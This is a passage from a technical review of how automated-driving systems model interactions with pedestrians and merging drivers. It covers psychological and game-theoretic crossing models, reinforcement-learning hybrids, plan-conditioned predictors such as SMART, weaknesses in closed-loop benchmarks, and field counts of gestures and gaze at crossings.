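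Human drivers with a clear lead passed the merging point first. All three models reproduced this pattern on both highways with an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 is an exact match. BIP-KM did as well as the others, although it had no information about the second vehicle. In most encounters, distance and speed already determine who goes first. The test also forecast one vehicle at a time while its neighbours followed their recorded paths, so the models predicted only one side of each encounter. Predicting the correct order is therefore not evidence that a model has captured an interaction.

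The models did worse at reproducing courtesy lane changes, in which a highway driver moves over to let a merging vehicle in. On US101, drivers changed lanes significantly more often in the five seconds before a merge if the two vehicles were due at the merging point within a second of each other (p = 0.0367). None of the three models reproduced this difference. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that these drivers reacted while the other vehicle was still far away, and that none of the models seemed able to learn an interaction over such a distance.

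CSP-LSTM had the lowest error of the three and predicted the fewest lane changes on both highways. Predicting fewer lane changes can lower the error. If lanes are 3.7 metres apart and one driver in ten changes lane, a model that never predicts a lane change has a sideways root-mean-square error of $3.7\times\sqrt{0.1}$, about 1.17 metres. A model that predicts a change for one driver in ten, chosen at random, matches the human rate of lane changes, but it is wrong about 18 per cent of drivers and has an error of 1.57 metres.

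The evidence on courtesy is weaker than the p-value suggests. Srinivasan and colleagues tested five time windows on each of two highways, and only one of the ten comparisons was significant. Ten independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one false positive about 40 per cent of the time. The US101 test data included only 111 merging vehicles. I-80 showed no such effect, perhaps because its heavier traffic left drivers little room to move over.

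The analysis also covered only each model's most likely path. A model that gave a lane change a 30 per cent probability in a conflict and 10 per cent otherwise would have learned something about courtesy, but the analysis would have counted no lane changes in either case. Still, a planner that relies on the most likely forecast would get no warning that the other driver might move over.

*SIREN-Bench* (2026), a newer test that also covers only vehicles, found a similar weakness in seven types of generated encounter with emergency vehicles. The best neural predictor had an ADE of 1.88 metres, while the constant-velocity rule had 1.44. The errors were largest where other drivers had to react to the emergency vehicle. Part of the gap arises because the networks were trained on ordinary highway and city traffic.

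### Five patterns at a crossing

Few encounters between a pedestrian and a car are as clear-cut as a merge with a long lead. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, started from five patterns that earlier studies had observed at crossings, and asked what a model must contain to produce them. In two of them the driver adapts:

- *Short-stopping*: a driver who yields brakes harder than necessary and stops well before the crossing, which encourages the pedestrian to go.
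- *Priority assertion*: a driver who does not yield speeds up.

In the other three the pedestrian adapts:

- *Yield acceptance hesitation*: she slows down before crossing in front of a car that is yielding.
- *Gap acceptance hesitation*: she slows down before crossing in front of a car that is not yielding, even though she has time to cross.
- *Early yield acceptance*: she starts to cross before the yielding car has stopped.

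The base model by Markkula and colleagues simulates a driver and a pedestrian who adjust their movement in small separate steps. Each picks the action with the highest value half a second ahead. Progress adds to the value, while effort, a collision course and breaking a priority rule subtract from it. They then added components from psychology and tested each version on a wide grid of settings, up to 100,000 for the most complex versions. A version counted as reproducing a pattern of human interaction if some plausible settings produced it.

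**Theory of mind** is a person's ability to reason about what others intend. In the model, each road user estimates the probability that the other will go first. The estimate can come from watching how the other moves, from working out what would be best for the other, or from both.

**Behavioural game theory** turns the second kind of reasoning into probabilities. Classical game theory assumes that people always choose their best option, while the behavioural version assumes only that they choose better options more often. If $A_{b|a}$ is the evidence that the other road user will do $b$ when I do $a$, then

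$$P(b\mid a)=\frac{e^{A_{b|a}}}{\sum_{b'}e^{A_{b'|a}}}$$

Suppose a driver estimates that a pedestrian's evidence for waiting is 0, and that her evidence for crossing is 0.5 if he brakes gently and 1.5 if he brakes hard. The probability that she crosses is then 0.62 if he brakes gently and 0.82 if he brakes hard, so he can gain by braking harder than he needs to.

**Long-term valuation** counts the total reward from passing first or second, with later rewards weighted less, instead of only the reward in the next half-second. The simulated driver's theory of mind is of little use without it, because nothing he does now changes what the pedestrian gains in the next half-second. When long-term valuation is included, braking hard visibly makes crossing more attractive to her, and the driver stops short.

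**Bayesian perception** means that a road user combines noisy measurements of the other's position over time into a best estimate. The noise grows with distance. Suppose a woman needs three seconds to cross and judges that a car will arrive in four, give or take one. The car is as likely to take five seconds, which gains her nothing extra, as three, in which case it may hit her, so she slows down to look again. When Markkula and colleagues added random noise directly to the values instead, the simulated pedestrians did not hesitate in this way.

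**Evidence accumulation** delays the decision. The model keeps a running total of each action's value and updates it with every new estimate:

$$\hat V(k)=\Big(1-\tfrac{\Delta t}{T}\Big)\hat V(k-1)+\tfrac{\Delta t}{T}\,V(k)$$

Here $V(k)$ is the new estimate, $\Delta t$ is the time between updates, and $T$ is a constant that sets how slowly the total changes. The road user acts only when an action's total exceeds the total for continuing as before by some threshold, so a single favourable estimate is not enough.

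| Pattern | What the model needed |
|---|---|
| Yield acceptance hesitation | Base model |
| Early yield acceptance | Base model, though it tended to start very early |
| Short-stopping | Long-term valuation, and a theory of mind that includes the other's response to one's own actions |
| Priority assertion | The same, and the effect was smaller than in real drivers |
| Gap acceptance hesitation | Theory of mind with the short view, or noisy perception with the long view |
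| Timing of crossings in an experiment | Bayesian perception and evidence accumulation together |

The last row comes from 7,200 trials in which 60 people in a virtual-reality room decided whether to cross between two approaching cars. Some crossed soon after the first car had passed. When the second car yielded, others waited until it had almost stopped. Only versions of the model with both components produced these two peaks in crossing times. Markkula and colleagues write that only a model with all the components explains all five patterns, but by their own tests evidence accumulation is needed to explain the timing data and not the five patterns.

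### Thirty-two drivers and thirty-two pedestrians

They then tested the model on people who could respond to each other. They connected a driving simulator to the virtual-reality room so that 32 driver-pedestrian pairs could meet in the same virtual street. The pedestrian stepped up to the kerb when the car was 3 to 7 seconds away, with or without a zebra crossing. Each pair completed 40 trials, for a total of 1,280. Without any fitting to these data, the model predicted well how the time gap and the zebra crossing affected the outcome.

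The comparison with the 32 pairs scored only who went first, and the highway study shows how little that can reveal. Kalantari (2023), in *Modelling vehicle-pedestrian interactions at unsignalised locations employing game-theoretic models*, a doctoral thesis based on the same experiment, fitted a statistical formula to the results. Each extra second multiplied the odds that the pedestrian went first by about 6, and a zebra crossing raised those odds about as much as 2.7 extra seconds. A formula with these two factors, and no theory of mind, would probably also predict most of the outcomes. The psychological model's advantage lies in modelling how the encounter unfolds, including the braking and hesitation, which the comparison did not score.

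The model also failed with some settings, in which one of the simulated road users stopped and never moved again. Markkula and colleagues left those settings out of the comparisons with human data.

### The game of chicken

Game theory describes situations in which each person's best choice depends on what the other chooses. Two road users who want the same space are playing a version of chicken. Suppose each loses 100 in a crash, 1 for the delay when yielding, and nothing when going while the other yields. The table gives the pedestrian's loss, then the driver's.

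| | Driver goes | Driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | 100, 100 | 0, 1 |
| Pedestrian yields | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. Here there are two obvious ones, in which one player always goes and the other always yields. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random. If the driver goes with probability $p$, going costs the pedestrian $100p$ on average, and yielding costs her 1. She has no reason to prefer either when

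$$100p=1,\qquad p=0.01$$

The same holds for the driver, so each goes 1 per cent of the time. Both yield in $0.99\times0.99$, or 98 per cent, of encounters. Exactly one goes in 2 per cent, and they collide in 1 of every 10,000. If they repeated this choice once a second with the same probabilities until at least one went, they would wait 50 seconds on average.

Real road users do not behave like this, and the mixed equilibrium also gets something else wrong. Suppose the driver loses only 20 in a crash, because the car protects him. The pedestrian's probability of going must make the driver indifferent, so it rises to 1 in 20, while the driver's stays at 1 in 100. The pedestrian, who is more vulnerable, then goes five times as often as the driver. In real encounters where both would arrive at the same time and the pedestrian has no priority, the vehicle almost always passes first, and the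 model by Markkula and colleagues reproduces this.

One remedy is to let the players move towards each other and choose again at every step. The review *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (Camara, Bellotto and colleagues, 2020) describes one such model, "sequential chicken", in which each player decelerates or continues. Researchers fitted a single number to pedestrians' choices in laboratory games, the ratio of the value of avoiding a collision to the value of saving time. In the table above, that ratio is 100.

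Another remedy is to drop the assumption that people play an equilibrium. Kalantari compared four game-theoretic models and a statistical one on the data from the 32 pairs, and concluded that the behaviour did not fit the Nash equilibrium. A model from behavioural game theory predicted the outcomes best and could also predict which encounters would take longest to resolve. The results were similar on recordings of real traffic in Leeds, but the differences between the models were smaller. Kalantari also found that pairs of participants varied a great deal, and no single set of costs can represent that variation.

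### A car that always yields

Now suppose the driver always yields. The pedestrian loses nothing by going and loses 1 by yielding, so she should always go, and the car takes the loss from yielding every time. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to argue that because automated vehicles will avoid risk, pedestrians will be able to behave "with impunity" at crosswalks. According to UC Santa Cruz, his university, he also concluded that this disadvantage would slow the vehicles in cities and might hamper their adoption.

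The argument holds only if the car can stop in time, as Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* points out. A pedestrian who steps out less than 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h is taking a serious risk, even if the car is programmed to yield. The argument also requires pedestrians to know which cars are automated, an assumption that The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* draws from Millard-Ball's paper.

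The game shows how much that second condition matters. Suppose that a share $q$ of the cars always yield and that human drivers go in two encounters out of three. A pedestrian who cannot tell the cars apart should step out only if

$$100\times(1-q)\times\tfrac{2}{3}<1$$

If a pedestrian cannot tell which cars are automated, stepping out requires more than 98.5 per cent of them to be automated. If she recognises automated cars by their sensors or markings, she can step out in front of the first one. The calculation is crude, because many human drivers would brake if she stepped out, but it suggests that a visible label could change behaviour long before automated cars are common.

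Once pedestrians had learned that such a car always stops, its manufacturer could not easily change that expectation. To make a pedestrian indifferent again between stepping out and waiting, the car would have to keep going and hit her once in every hundred times she stepped out.

A trajectory predictor trained on pedestrians' encounters with human drivers would keep predicting that pedestrians hesitate at the kerb, even if they no longer did. The model has no explicit terms for the probability or severity of a crash, so an engineer could not correct the prediction by adjusting them.

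### Understanding against scale

The main argument for models built from psychology is that they have explicit terms for a road user's perceptions, costs and expectations of others. An engineer can lower a simulated pedestrian's estimate that the car will keep going and observe how her crossings change. These models can also predict the effects of interventions, because her choice follows from her own costs and perceptions, though the predictions are only as good as the assumed costs. They include feedback because each road user's choice depends on the other's expected response. Markkula and colleagues object that research on predicting intentions largely treats other people's movement as something a car can passively estimate, even though the car helps cause it.

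*Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) argues that neural crossing predictors are often not reliable for long enough for a car to plan its approach with them. It describes evidence accumulation as a promising way to model how pedestrians decide whether to cross.

The argument against these models is that they become unmanageable in a busy street. Two road users can pass in only two orders, and the model by Markkula and colleagues saves a lot of computation by considering just those. Three road users can pass in 6 orders, and six in 720, and each road user may also respond to all the others. Camara and colleagues also warned that game-theoretic models can require a lot of computation. Real streets also contain parked vans that block the view, groups of friends and people looking at phones, and modellers would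 have to write a rule for each. Markkula and colleagues say that their approach is nearing its limits and that machine learning is the natural alternative, but they warn that training a network to minimise trajectory error does not guarantee human-like interaction.

### Putting human limits into a learned model

Two recent hybrid models keep the human limits described in psychology but have a neural network learn the behaviour. They use reinforcement learning, in which a simulated road user tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. The modeller has to specify what a pedestrian can perceive, how she can move and what she wants, but not how she hesitates.

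Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025), in *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, trained a simulated pedestrian and driver together, so that each learned to respond to the other. The simulation copied a zebra crossing in Leeds. Each earned 40 points for getting through, minus half a point per second, and lost 40 for a collision. The driver also lost 30 for failing to yield to a pedestrian at the crossing.

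The visual limits make both the driver and the pedestrian uncertain about distant positions, and the pedestrian is also uncertain about positions away from the centre of her gaze. Because of the motor limits, she can change speed only from one step to the next, which takes effort, and the driver's braking builds up gradually. The researchers fitted eight parameters to recordings to describe how these limits vary across the population.

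They compared four versions with a small neural network that learned by imitating the people recorded in 34 real encounters, each six seconds long.

| Model | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation network | 5.92 | 11.54 |
| Reinforcement learning, no human limits | 5.17 | 11.79 |
| With visual limits | 4.60 | 11.36 |
| With motor limits | 5.61 | 9.41 |
| With both | 2.87 | 5.41 |

Without motor limits, simulated pedestrians dashed across and always went first. The imitation network did well when the vehicle went first, but in one encounter in which the driver yielded to the pedestrian, its car stopped after passing the crossing. With both limits, the model produced some encounters in which the driver yielded, some in which the pedestrian crossed without needing the driver to yield, and some in which the vehicle went first. The simulated pedestrian also learned to look towards the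 approaching car when it mattered, although looking earned no reward.

The hybrid model performed worst in contested interactions. When the real vehicle had gone first, the model usually had the pedestrian go first, and when it got the order right, the simulated driver was too aggressive.

The design of the comparison also favours the hybrid, because 34 encounters are far too few for a neural network to learn from, and the test included neither a predictor trained on a large dataset nor the constant-velocity rule. Wang, Dogar and Markkula present it as a test with little data, and it is fair evidence of how the models perform under that condition. Clean examples are also rare. The site's recordings contained 311 pedestrians walking in the chosen direction and 49,167 vehicles, but only 77 pairs met the conditions for a one-to-one encounter, and the researchers then dropped those that overlapped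 for less than six seconds.

Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) modelled pedestrians on busier streets with several lanes in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*. Their simulated pedestrian perceives at most two approaching vehicles per lane, makes a new decision every 0.3 seconds, and can stop, walk, run or step back. They report that the model reproduced the direction of all ten documented patterns they looked for. For example, the simulated pedestrian hesitated more in dense traffic and was more likely to cross when a car would take longer to arrive.

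The match for impatience is one of the weaker ones. In the test, the pedestrian repeatedly faced the same gap, which she rejected the first time, and the share of trials in which she had accepted it rose with time. But that share is cumulative, so it cannot fall. A pedestrian with a constant 10 per cent chance of accepting each gap would have accepted one by the third attempt in 27 per cent of trials, without becoming more impatient. It is also uncertain whether people become more willing to cross as they wait. Kalantari found that people who had waited longer since their previous crossing were less likely to go first, though that measure of waiting differs from the time spent at a kerb watching cars go by.

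In 10,000 simulated crossings, the pedestrian reached the other side in 82.3 per cent, gave up in 10.2 per cent and collided with a vehicle in 7.5 per cent. The standard pedestrian in the CARLA simulator collided in 23.3 per cent of crossings. Both collision rates are far higher than in real traffic, so an automated car trained against the first pedestrian might learn to be more cautious than real streets require.

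The pedestrian in this simulation learned to react to vehicles that did not yield to her. When the researchers continued her training among slower, sparser vehicles that yielded much more often, she hesitated less, turned back less and walked straight across more often. The game of chicken predicts this change for a street where cars always yield, although the lower speed and density could account for some of it.

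Wang, Ebel and colleagues also list which of the ten patterns earlier kinds of model cover. In their list, deep-learning predictors cover only one, that pedestrians are more willing to cross when a car will take longer to reach them. The researchers compiled the list from published work and did not run these predictors through the ten tests, so the predictors may reproduce more patterns than the list suggests.

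## Predictors that respond to the vehicle's own plan

In the psychological models, researchers write the feedback between driver and pedestrian into the equations by hand. A neural predictor can also represent some of this feedback if its forecast for the pedestrian changes with the car's planned movement. Several current systems do this by generating traffic one step at a time, as a language model generates text.

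### Generating traffic one step at a time

Both planners and simulators use SMART, a network of this kind. Clustering software first sorts short pieces of recorded movement into a fixed vocabulary of "motion tokens" (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025, *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*). One token might stand for moving half a metre straight ahead, and another for standing still. A version for the nuPlan recordings has 1,024 tokens (*Driving is a Game*, 2025).

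For each road user, the network applies attention to that road user's own earlier movement, to the map and to the other road users, and then gives every token a probability. The program draws one token per road user, moves them all, and repeats this until it has covered the whole forecast:

$$P(S_{1:T}\mid S_0,C)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi(k_t^i\mid S_{<t},C)$$

Here $S_t$ is the positions of all road users at step $t$, $C$ is the map, and $k_t^i$ is the token for road user $i$. If the network also draws tokens for the ego vehicle, it produces a joint prediction. The same network produces a plan-conditioned prediction if a planner fixes the ego vehicle's positions to a candidate plan and the network draws tokens only for the other road users.

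Suppose the network gives a woman at the kerb a 10 per cent chance of stepping into the road during the first time step. If she is still on the kerb after that, her chance of stepping out during the second is 60 per cent if the car braked during the first step and 5 per cent if it held its speed. The probability that she is in the road by the end of the second step is therefore $0.1+0.9\times0.6=0.64$ under the braking plan and $0.1+0.9\times0.05=0.145$ under the other. The 10 per cent chance in the first step is the same for both plans, because the prediction for each step depends only on earlier steps.

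All road users choose simultaneously within a time step, so a driver and a pedestrian can both decide to go. The network can correct this only at the next step.

Training a network on recordings one step at a time also lets small errors add up over a long forecast, until the network faces scenes unlike any in its training data. Pei and colleagues start from a common remedy, in which the network generates a whole scene. At each step, trainers pick the one of its most likely tokens that is closest to the recorded path, and the network learns to choose that token. This keeps forecasts stable, but the target is still what the pedestrian did in the recording, even if the generated car is doing something else.

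### Asking what others would do under each candidate plan

A predict-then-plan system runs its predictor once and checks every candidate path for the car against that forecast, so the predicted pedestrian behaves the same whether the car brakes or accelerates. A plan-conditioned system needs a new forecast for each candidate path. It also has a circular dependency, because the planner needs a forecast to choose a plan and the predictor needs the plan to make a forecast.

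*Driving is a Game* deals with this by iterative best response, a procedure from game theory in which each player's plan is adjusted in turn to the others'. Mustafa and colleagues, in the method they published in August 2026, sample many plans and forecast the reactions to each. Their planner repeats the following steps in every cycle:

1. It takes the plan left over from the previous cycle and adds random changes to the controls, which gives a set of candidate action sequences. A model of the car's dynamics turns each sequence into a path.
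2. It groups similar sequences and picks one representative per group. For each representative, a reduced version of SMART generates several possible futures for the other road users while the car follows that path.
3. It estimates the risk of collision. SMART's token probabilities, multiplied together, give the likelihood of each generated future. The planner puts a bell-shaped distribution around each predicted position, weights it by that likelihood, and calculates the chance of an overlap with the car. If the chance is 10 per cent for one vehicle and 20 per cent for another, the combined risk is $1-0.9\times0.8=0.28$.
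4. It adds up the cost of each sequence, which rises with distance from the intended route, with deviation from the intended speed and with collision risk. A large extra penalty applies when the risk exceeds a threshold.
5. It averages the sequences, giving cheaper ones more weight, carries out only the first action of the average, and starts again.

The weight of sequence $i$ with cost $S_i$ is

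$$w_i=\frac{e^{-(S_i-S_{\min})/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{-(S_j-S_{\min})/\beta}}$$

where $S_{\min}$ is the lowest cost and $\beta$ acts as a temperature. With costs of 1, 2 and 4 and a temperature of 1, the three exponentials are 1, 0.37 and 0.05. Dividing by their sum, 1.42, gives weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If the three sequences begin with braking at 3 metres per second squared, braking at 1 and accelerating at 1, the car brakes at about 2.3. At a temperature of 0.25, the cheapest sequence would get 98 per cent of the weight.

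Averaging two equally good plans can produce a bad one. Passing before a pedestrian and passing after her may both be safe, but the average of the two brings the car to the crossing while she is there. Sampling close to a single previous plan makes this less likely, but the formula does not rule it out.

The method can also favor paths that inch forward. If a candidate path edges into the next lane, the generated drivers tend either to make room or to close the gap, and SMART's likelihoods then concentrate on fewer futures. This lowers the estimated risk of a workable gap, and so lowers the penalty on the path that revealed the gap was workable. Mustafa and colleagues did not need a separate reward for gathering information.

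### Results in merges and left turns

The planner was tested in the nuPlan simulator in three scenarios: merging into an adjacent lane, merging from an on-ramp, and turning left across oncoming traffic. Four simpler planners used the same predictor and sampling method, so the differences in their results come from how each planner used the forecasts.

| Forecasts used by the planner | Merged into adjacent lane | Collisions, on-ramp | Collisions, left turn | Deadlocks, left turn |
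|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Independent of the car's plan | 37.5% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Conditioned on the previous cycle's plan only | 56.25% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Conditioned on each candidate, likeliest future only | 62.5% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Conditioned on each candidate, likelihoods fixed over the forecast | 56.25% | 15% | 10% | 30% |

In the on-ramp scenario, all three simpler plan-conditioned planners collided more often than the predict-then-plan planner, whose forecasts ignored the car's plan. The simpler planners wrongly predicted that the approaching vehicle would yield, as one would expect from overconfident forecasts that treat the car as the leader. The full method merged in 8.3 seconds on average, compared with 11.5 seconds for predict-then-plan.

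Every other road user in the three scenarios was a vehicle, so these figures are not evidence about pedestrians. The samples are also small: Mustafa and colleagues describe 20 runs per scenario, and no collisions in 20 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14 per cent. The merge rates in the first column are all multiples of one sixteenth, and some, such as 56.25 per cent, cannot come from 20 runs.

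The simulated drivers followed a rule-based model with a cooperativeness level that varied from run to run. This was a sensible choice because it tested the planner against drivers that its own predictor had not generated. It also suits probing unusually well, because the planner only has to learn a driver's fixed level of cooperativeness once, whereas a pedestrian may lean forward, notice a second car and step back.

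SMART learns from recordings, so it can still underestimate how many pedestrians would step out in front of a car that holds its speed. If all the generated futures show a pedestrian waiting, the planner calculates a low risk.

### Braking so that a pedestrian can read it

In *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025), Markus Amann, Malte Probst and colleagues present a planner that chooses the car's motion partly by whether a pedestrian could tell from it that the car will yield. The planner uses a short formula, not a neural network, to predict the chance that the pedestrian crosses, with parameters estimated from experiments on human participants.

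The formula uses the time gap $\tau$, which is the car's distance $d$ divided by its speed $v$, and the rate at which that gap changes:

$$\dot\tau=-\frac{a\,d}{v^2}-1$$

where $a$ is the car's acceleration, negative when it brakes. For a car at constant speed, $\dot\tau$ is $-1$, since the gap shrinks by one second every second. A car that brakes steadily so as to stop exactly where the pedestrian wants to cross has $\dot\tau=-0.5$. Its time gap is still shrinking, which is why such a stop is hard to recognise until late. Above zero, the gap grows.

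Two S-shaped curves turn these numbers into probabilities, and the model mixes them:

$$\alpha=0.37\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.7(\dot\tau-0.5)}}+0.63\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.2(\tau-5)}}$$

The result $\alpha$ is the chance that she decides to cross at one look. For a car 30 metres away at 10 metres per second, a gap of three seconds, the formula gives:

| What the car does | $\dot\tau$ | Chance of crossing at this look |
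|---|---|---|
| Holds its speed | −1 | 8% |
| Brakes at 1.7 m/s², to stop at her crossing point | −0.5 | 11% |
| Brakes at 5 m/s² | +0.5 | 24% |

The pedestrian looks once a second, and the chance that she has crossed by a given time is one minus the product of all her chances of staying:

$$P(\text{crossed})=1-\prod_k(1-\alpha_k)$$

The planner lays out a grid of places and times that the car could reach within ten seconds, in steps of 1 metre and 0.2 seconds. It calculates the smoothest trajectory to each grid point and discards those the car cannot drive. For each remaining trajectory, it calculates how the car would continue to the crossing point and how likely the pedestrian would be to cross at each moment. It chooses the plan with the lowest joint cost, which combines the car's comfort and progress with the pedestrian's progress and expected waiting time.

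Amann and colleagues worked through three cases, each with the car starting at 10 metres per second. From 40 metres away, the car yields, braking early enough that the time gap grows for a while, as a signal to the pedestrian. From 90 metres, the planner predicts that the pedestrian will accept the gap at once, and the car speeds up slightly. From 30 metres, the car drives on, because a brief hard brake would be uncomfortable without making its intention clear. It could have stopped comfortably from there, but the weights Amann and colleagues chose for each side's time and comfort favour driving on.

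The joint cost also has no term for a collision, which matters in the 30-metre case. If the car holds its speed and the pedestrian looks three, two and one seconds before it arrives, the formula gives a total chance of about 15 per cent that she steps out in front of it. A real vehicle would need a separate collision check.

According to the paper, the results are theoretical and preliminary, with no tests on people yet, and the model does not represent individual pedestrians' preferences. The model also treats each look as though the pedestrian were deciding for the first time. A person who has just rejected a three-second gap is unlikely to accept a two-second one, but in the model each new look adds to the chance that she crosses. If she looks twice a second instead of once, that chance rises from 15 per cent to about 25 per cent, although nothing else about her or the car has changed.

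The planner responds to a pedestrian's behaviour only by replanning from the new situation. Within a single plan, the car does not react to her hesitation, although its motion influences her. The model also assumes that she wants to cross, because it does not estimate her intention. Amann and colleagues intend to test the planner with people under controlled conditions.

### What closed-loop benchmarks measure

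A planner that relies on other road users reacting to it needs to be tested in traffic that reacts. *Driving is a Game* uses three kinds of simulated traffic: vehicles that replay their recorded paths, vehicles that obey a car-following rule, and vehicles controlled by SMART. Under the car-following rule, a driver responds mainly to the vehicle ahead.

The choice of simulated traffic affects which planner scores best. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced nuPlan's rule-following vehicles with learned ones. On a set of hard scenarios, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3 points, while the learned PlanTF rose from 60.3 to 73.4. The score for the human drivers' recorded paths rose from 68.8 to 85.9, which suggests that the learned traffic fits human driving better. Some of the learned planners' gain may come from their similarity to the simulated drivers rather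 than from better driving, since both imitate recorded drivers.

The main public benchmark for simulated road users is Waymo's *Sim Agents*. From one second of recorded traffic, an entry must generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds, including every car, pedestrian and cyclist in the scene. The simulated people and the automated vehicle may respond only to what the others have already done.

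The score rises with the estimated probability of what happened in the recording, based on the 32 versions. If a pedestrian does not collide with anyone in the recording but does in 8 of the 32 versions, the collision part of her score is about $24/32$, or 0.75. Pei and colleagues list the 2025 weights: 25 per cent each for collisions and leaving the drivable area, 10 per cent each for distance to the nearest object and time to collision, and 5 per cent each for six measures of speed, turning, road position and red-light running.

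| Entry | Year | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 2025 leaderboard | 0.3985 |
| SMART | 2025 leaderboard | 0.7814 |
| SMART-R1, by Pei and colleagues | 2025 | 0.7858 |
| AutoWorld | 2026 | 0.7865 |

SMART-R1 ranked first on the leaderboard when Pei and colleagues submitted it. The 2026 figure comes from *AutoWorld* (2026), and the constant-velocity figure from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026). Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

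Waymo pools its results across all road users, and neither Waymo nor Pei and colleagues report separate results for pedestrians. Pei and colleagues show two versions of one generated scene. In the first, a car slows for a crossing pedestrian, and in the second, the same car turns quickly instead.

The measures also fit pedestrians badly. Time to collision and red-light running apply only to vehicles and together make up 15 per cent of the score. Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, which analyses the benchmark's code, reports that leaving the drivable area counts once per simulated version, no matter when it happens or how long it lasts. A pedestrian who starts on the pavement is already outside that area, so this measure, which makes up a quarter of the score, does not show whether she crosses.

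Cornelisse also found that the benchmark ignores timing. It compares the mix of speeds in the simulation with the mix in the recording over the whole eight seconds. A woman who waits four seconds for a car to pass and then walks for four has the same mix of speeds as one who walks first and then stands on the far side, so the speed measure does not show whether she or the car went first. Distance to the nearest object may reflect some of the difference, but it counts for only a tenth of the score.

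Near the top of the leaderboard, a higher score may mean little. On recordings without collisions or off-road driving, Cornelisse found that even a perfect copy of the recorded movement scored only 0.82. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary scenes, 4.2 per cent of recorded paths contained a collision, almost certainly because of labelling errors. A policy that copied the human paths but never collided or left the road scored 0.72, which would have put it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports a similar mismatch, in which a version of SMART had the highest realism score but collided more often than policies trained mainly in simulation.

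A model's realism on undisturbed scenes is also a poor guide to how it reacts to an unfamiliar vehicle. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) makes the automated vehicle depart from its recorded behaviour and counts the collisions and near misses that follow. All the learned models did much better than replaying the recorded traffic, but fine-tuning that raised the SMART model's realism made its reactions slightly worse. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) found that simulation models are biased towards scenes in which they control every road user. In one example, the automated vehicle stops at a yellow light, as it did in the recording, and the simulated car behind drives into it.

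### Simulated pedestrians learned from recordings

The accuracy of a closed-loop test depends on its simulated people, and the leading simulators learn how people behave from the same kind of recordings as the predictors under test. A simulator can therefore share the flaw that the test is meant to find. Suppose the predictor and the simulated pedestrians both learned the plan-conditioned figure of 5 per cent from the 100 encounters, instead of the interventional 43 per cent. When the car keeps going in the test, about 50 pedestrians in 1,000 step out, so the forecast looks accurate, but on the street about 430 would. Waymo's rule that simulated people may respond only to the past does not prevent this, because step-by-step models can make the same error.

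Developers can also vary the simulated behaviour, and the results depend heavily on the setting. In *Apollo World* (2026), the automated vehicle collided in 3.8 per cent of cases in scenes with dense interactions when the simulated traffic used its default behaviour, 2.1 per cent when it was most conservative and 15.6 per cent when it was most aggressive. Testing across this range helps to find weak points, but developers cannot tell which collision rate is realistic without knowing how real people would treat the vehicle.

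The pedestrian model by Wang, Ebel and colleagues learns from rewards in a simulator, so it does not copy recorded drivers' habits. How boldly it crosses depends on the rewards and penalties they set, such as 40 points for reaching the far side and a loss of 120 for being hit. They acknowledge that these values are assumptions, and that the simulated pedestrian has no model of gaze and does not infer what a driver intends.

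## How pedestrians and drivers communicate

Most trajectory predictors have no input for gestures, horns or headlights, and few have one for gaze. How much accuracy they lose as a result depends on how often people use these signals and whether the signals add anything to what people can infer from movement.

### Seven hundred encounters at the roadside

Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, counted signals at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich, on roads with a speed limit of 50 km/h. Drivers had priority at five of the sites, and the sixth was a zebra crossing. Two observers near the road, one watching the pedestrian and the other the driver, recorded what they saw by voice. They made 989 observations and kept the 701 in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approached the same space at about the same time.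 The totals below differ because some encounters have missing details.

| What the observers recorded | Encounters |
|---|---|
| Driver sounded the horn | 0 of 697 |
| Driver flashed the headlights | 2 of 697 |
| Driver made a hand gesture | 19 of 475 |
| Pedestrian made a hand gesture | 38 of 700 |
| Pedestrian looked towards the vehicle or driver | 620 of 697 |
| Vehicle slowed for the pedestrian | 180 of 701 |

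About 4 per cent of drivers and 5 per cent of pedestrians made hand gestures. The counts cover the time from the pedestrian's approach to her reaching the far side, so they would include a wave of thanks halfway across. The share whose gestures helped settle who went first is therefore probably smaller. However, the observers may have missed some drivers' gestures because of reflections on the glass.

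By contrast, 89 per cent of pedestrians looked. Looking is useful to the pedestrian, but when nearly everyone does it, looking alone is a weak predictor of who will cross. That may be why Li and colleagues' predictor did not improve when they gave it data on whether a participant was looking at a shuttle.

The observers had also planned to record eye contact, but dropped it after the pilot sessions because they could not be certain when it occurred. Instead, a researcher questioned 144 pedestrians who had just crossed. Only 27 per cent reported using eye contact to signal that they meant to cross, and about half of those in Leeds and Athens reported using no information from the driver. Lee, Madigan and colleagues limit their conclusion to roads of this speed. They expect more explicit communication on slower roads, at short distances and in deadlocks, where each side waits for the other.

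### Eye contact at short range

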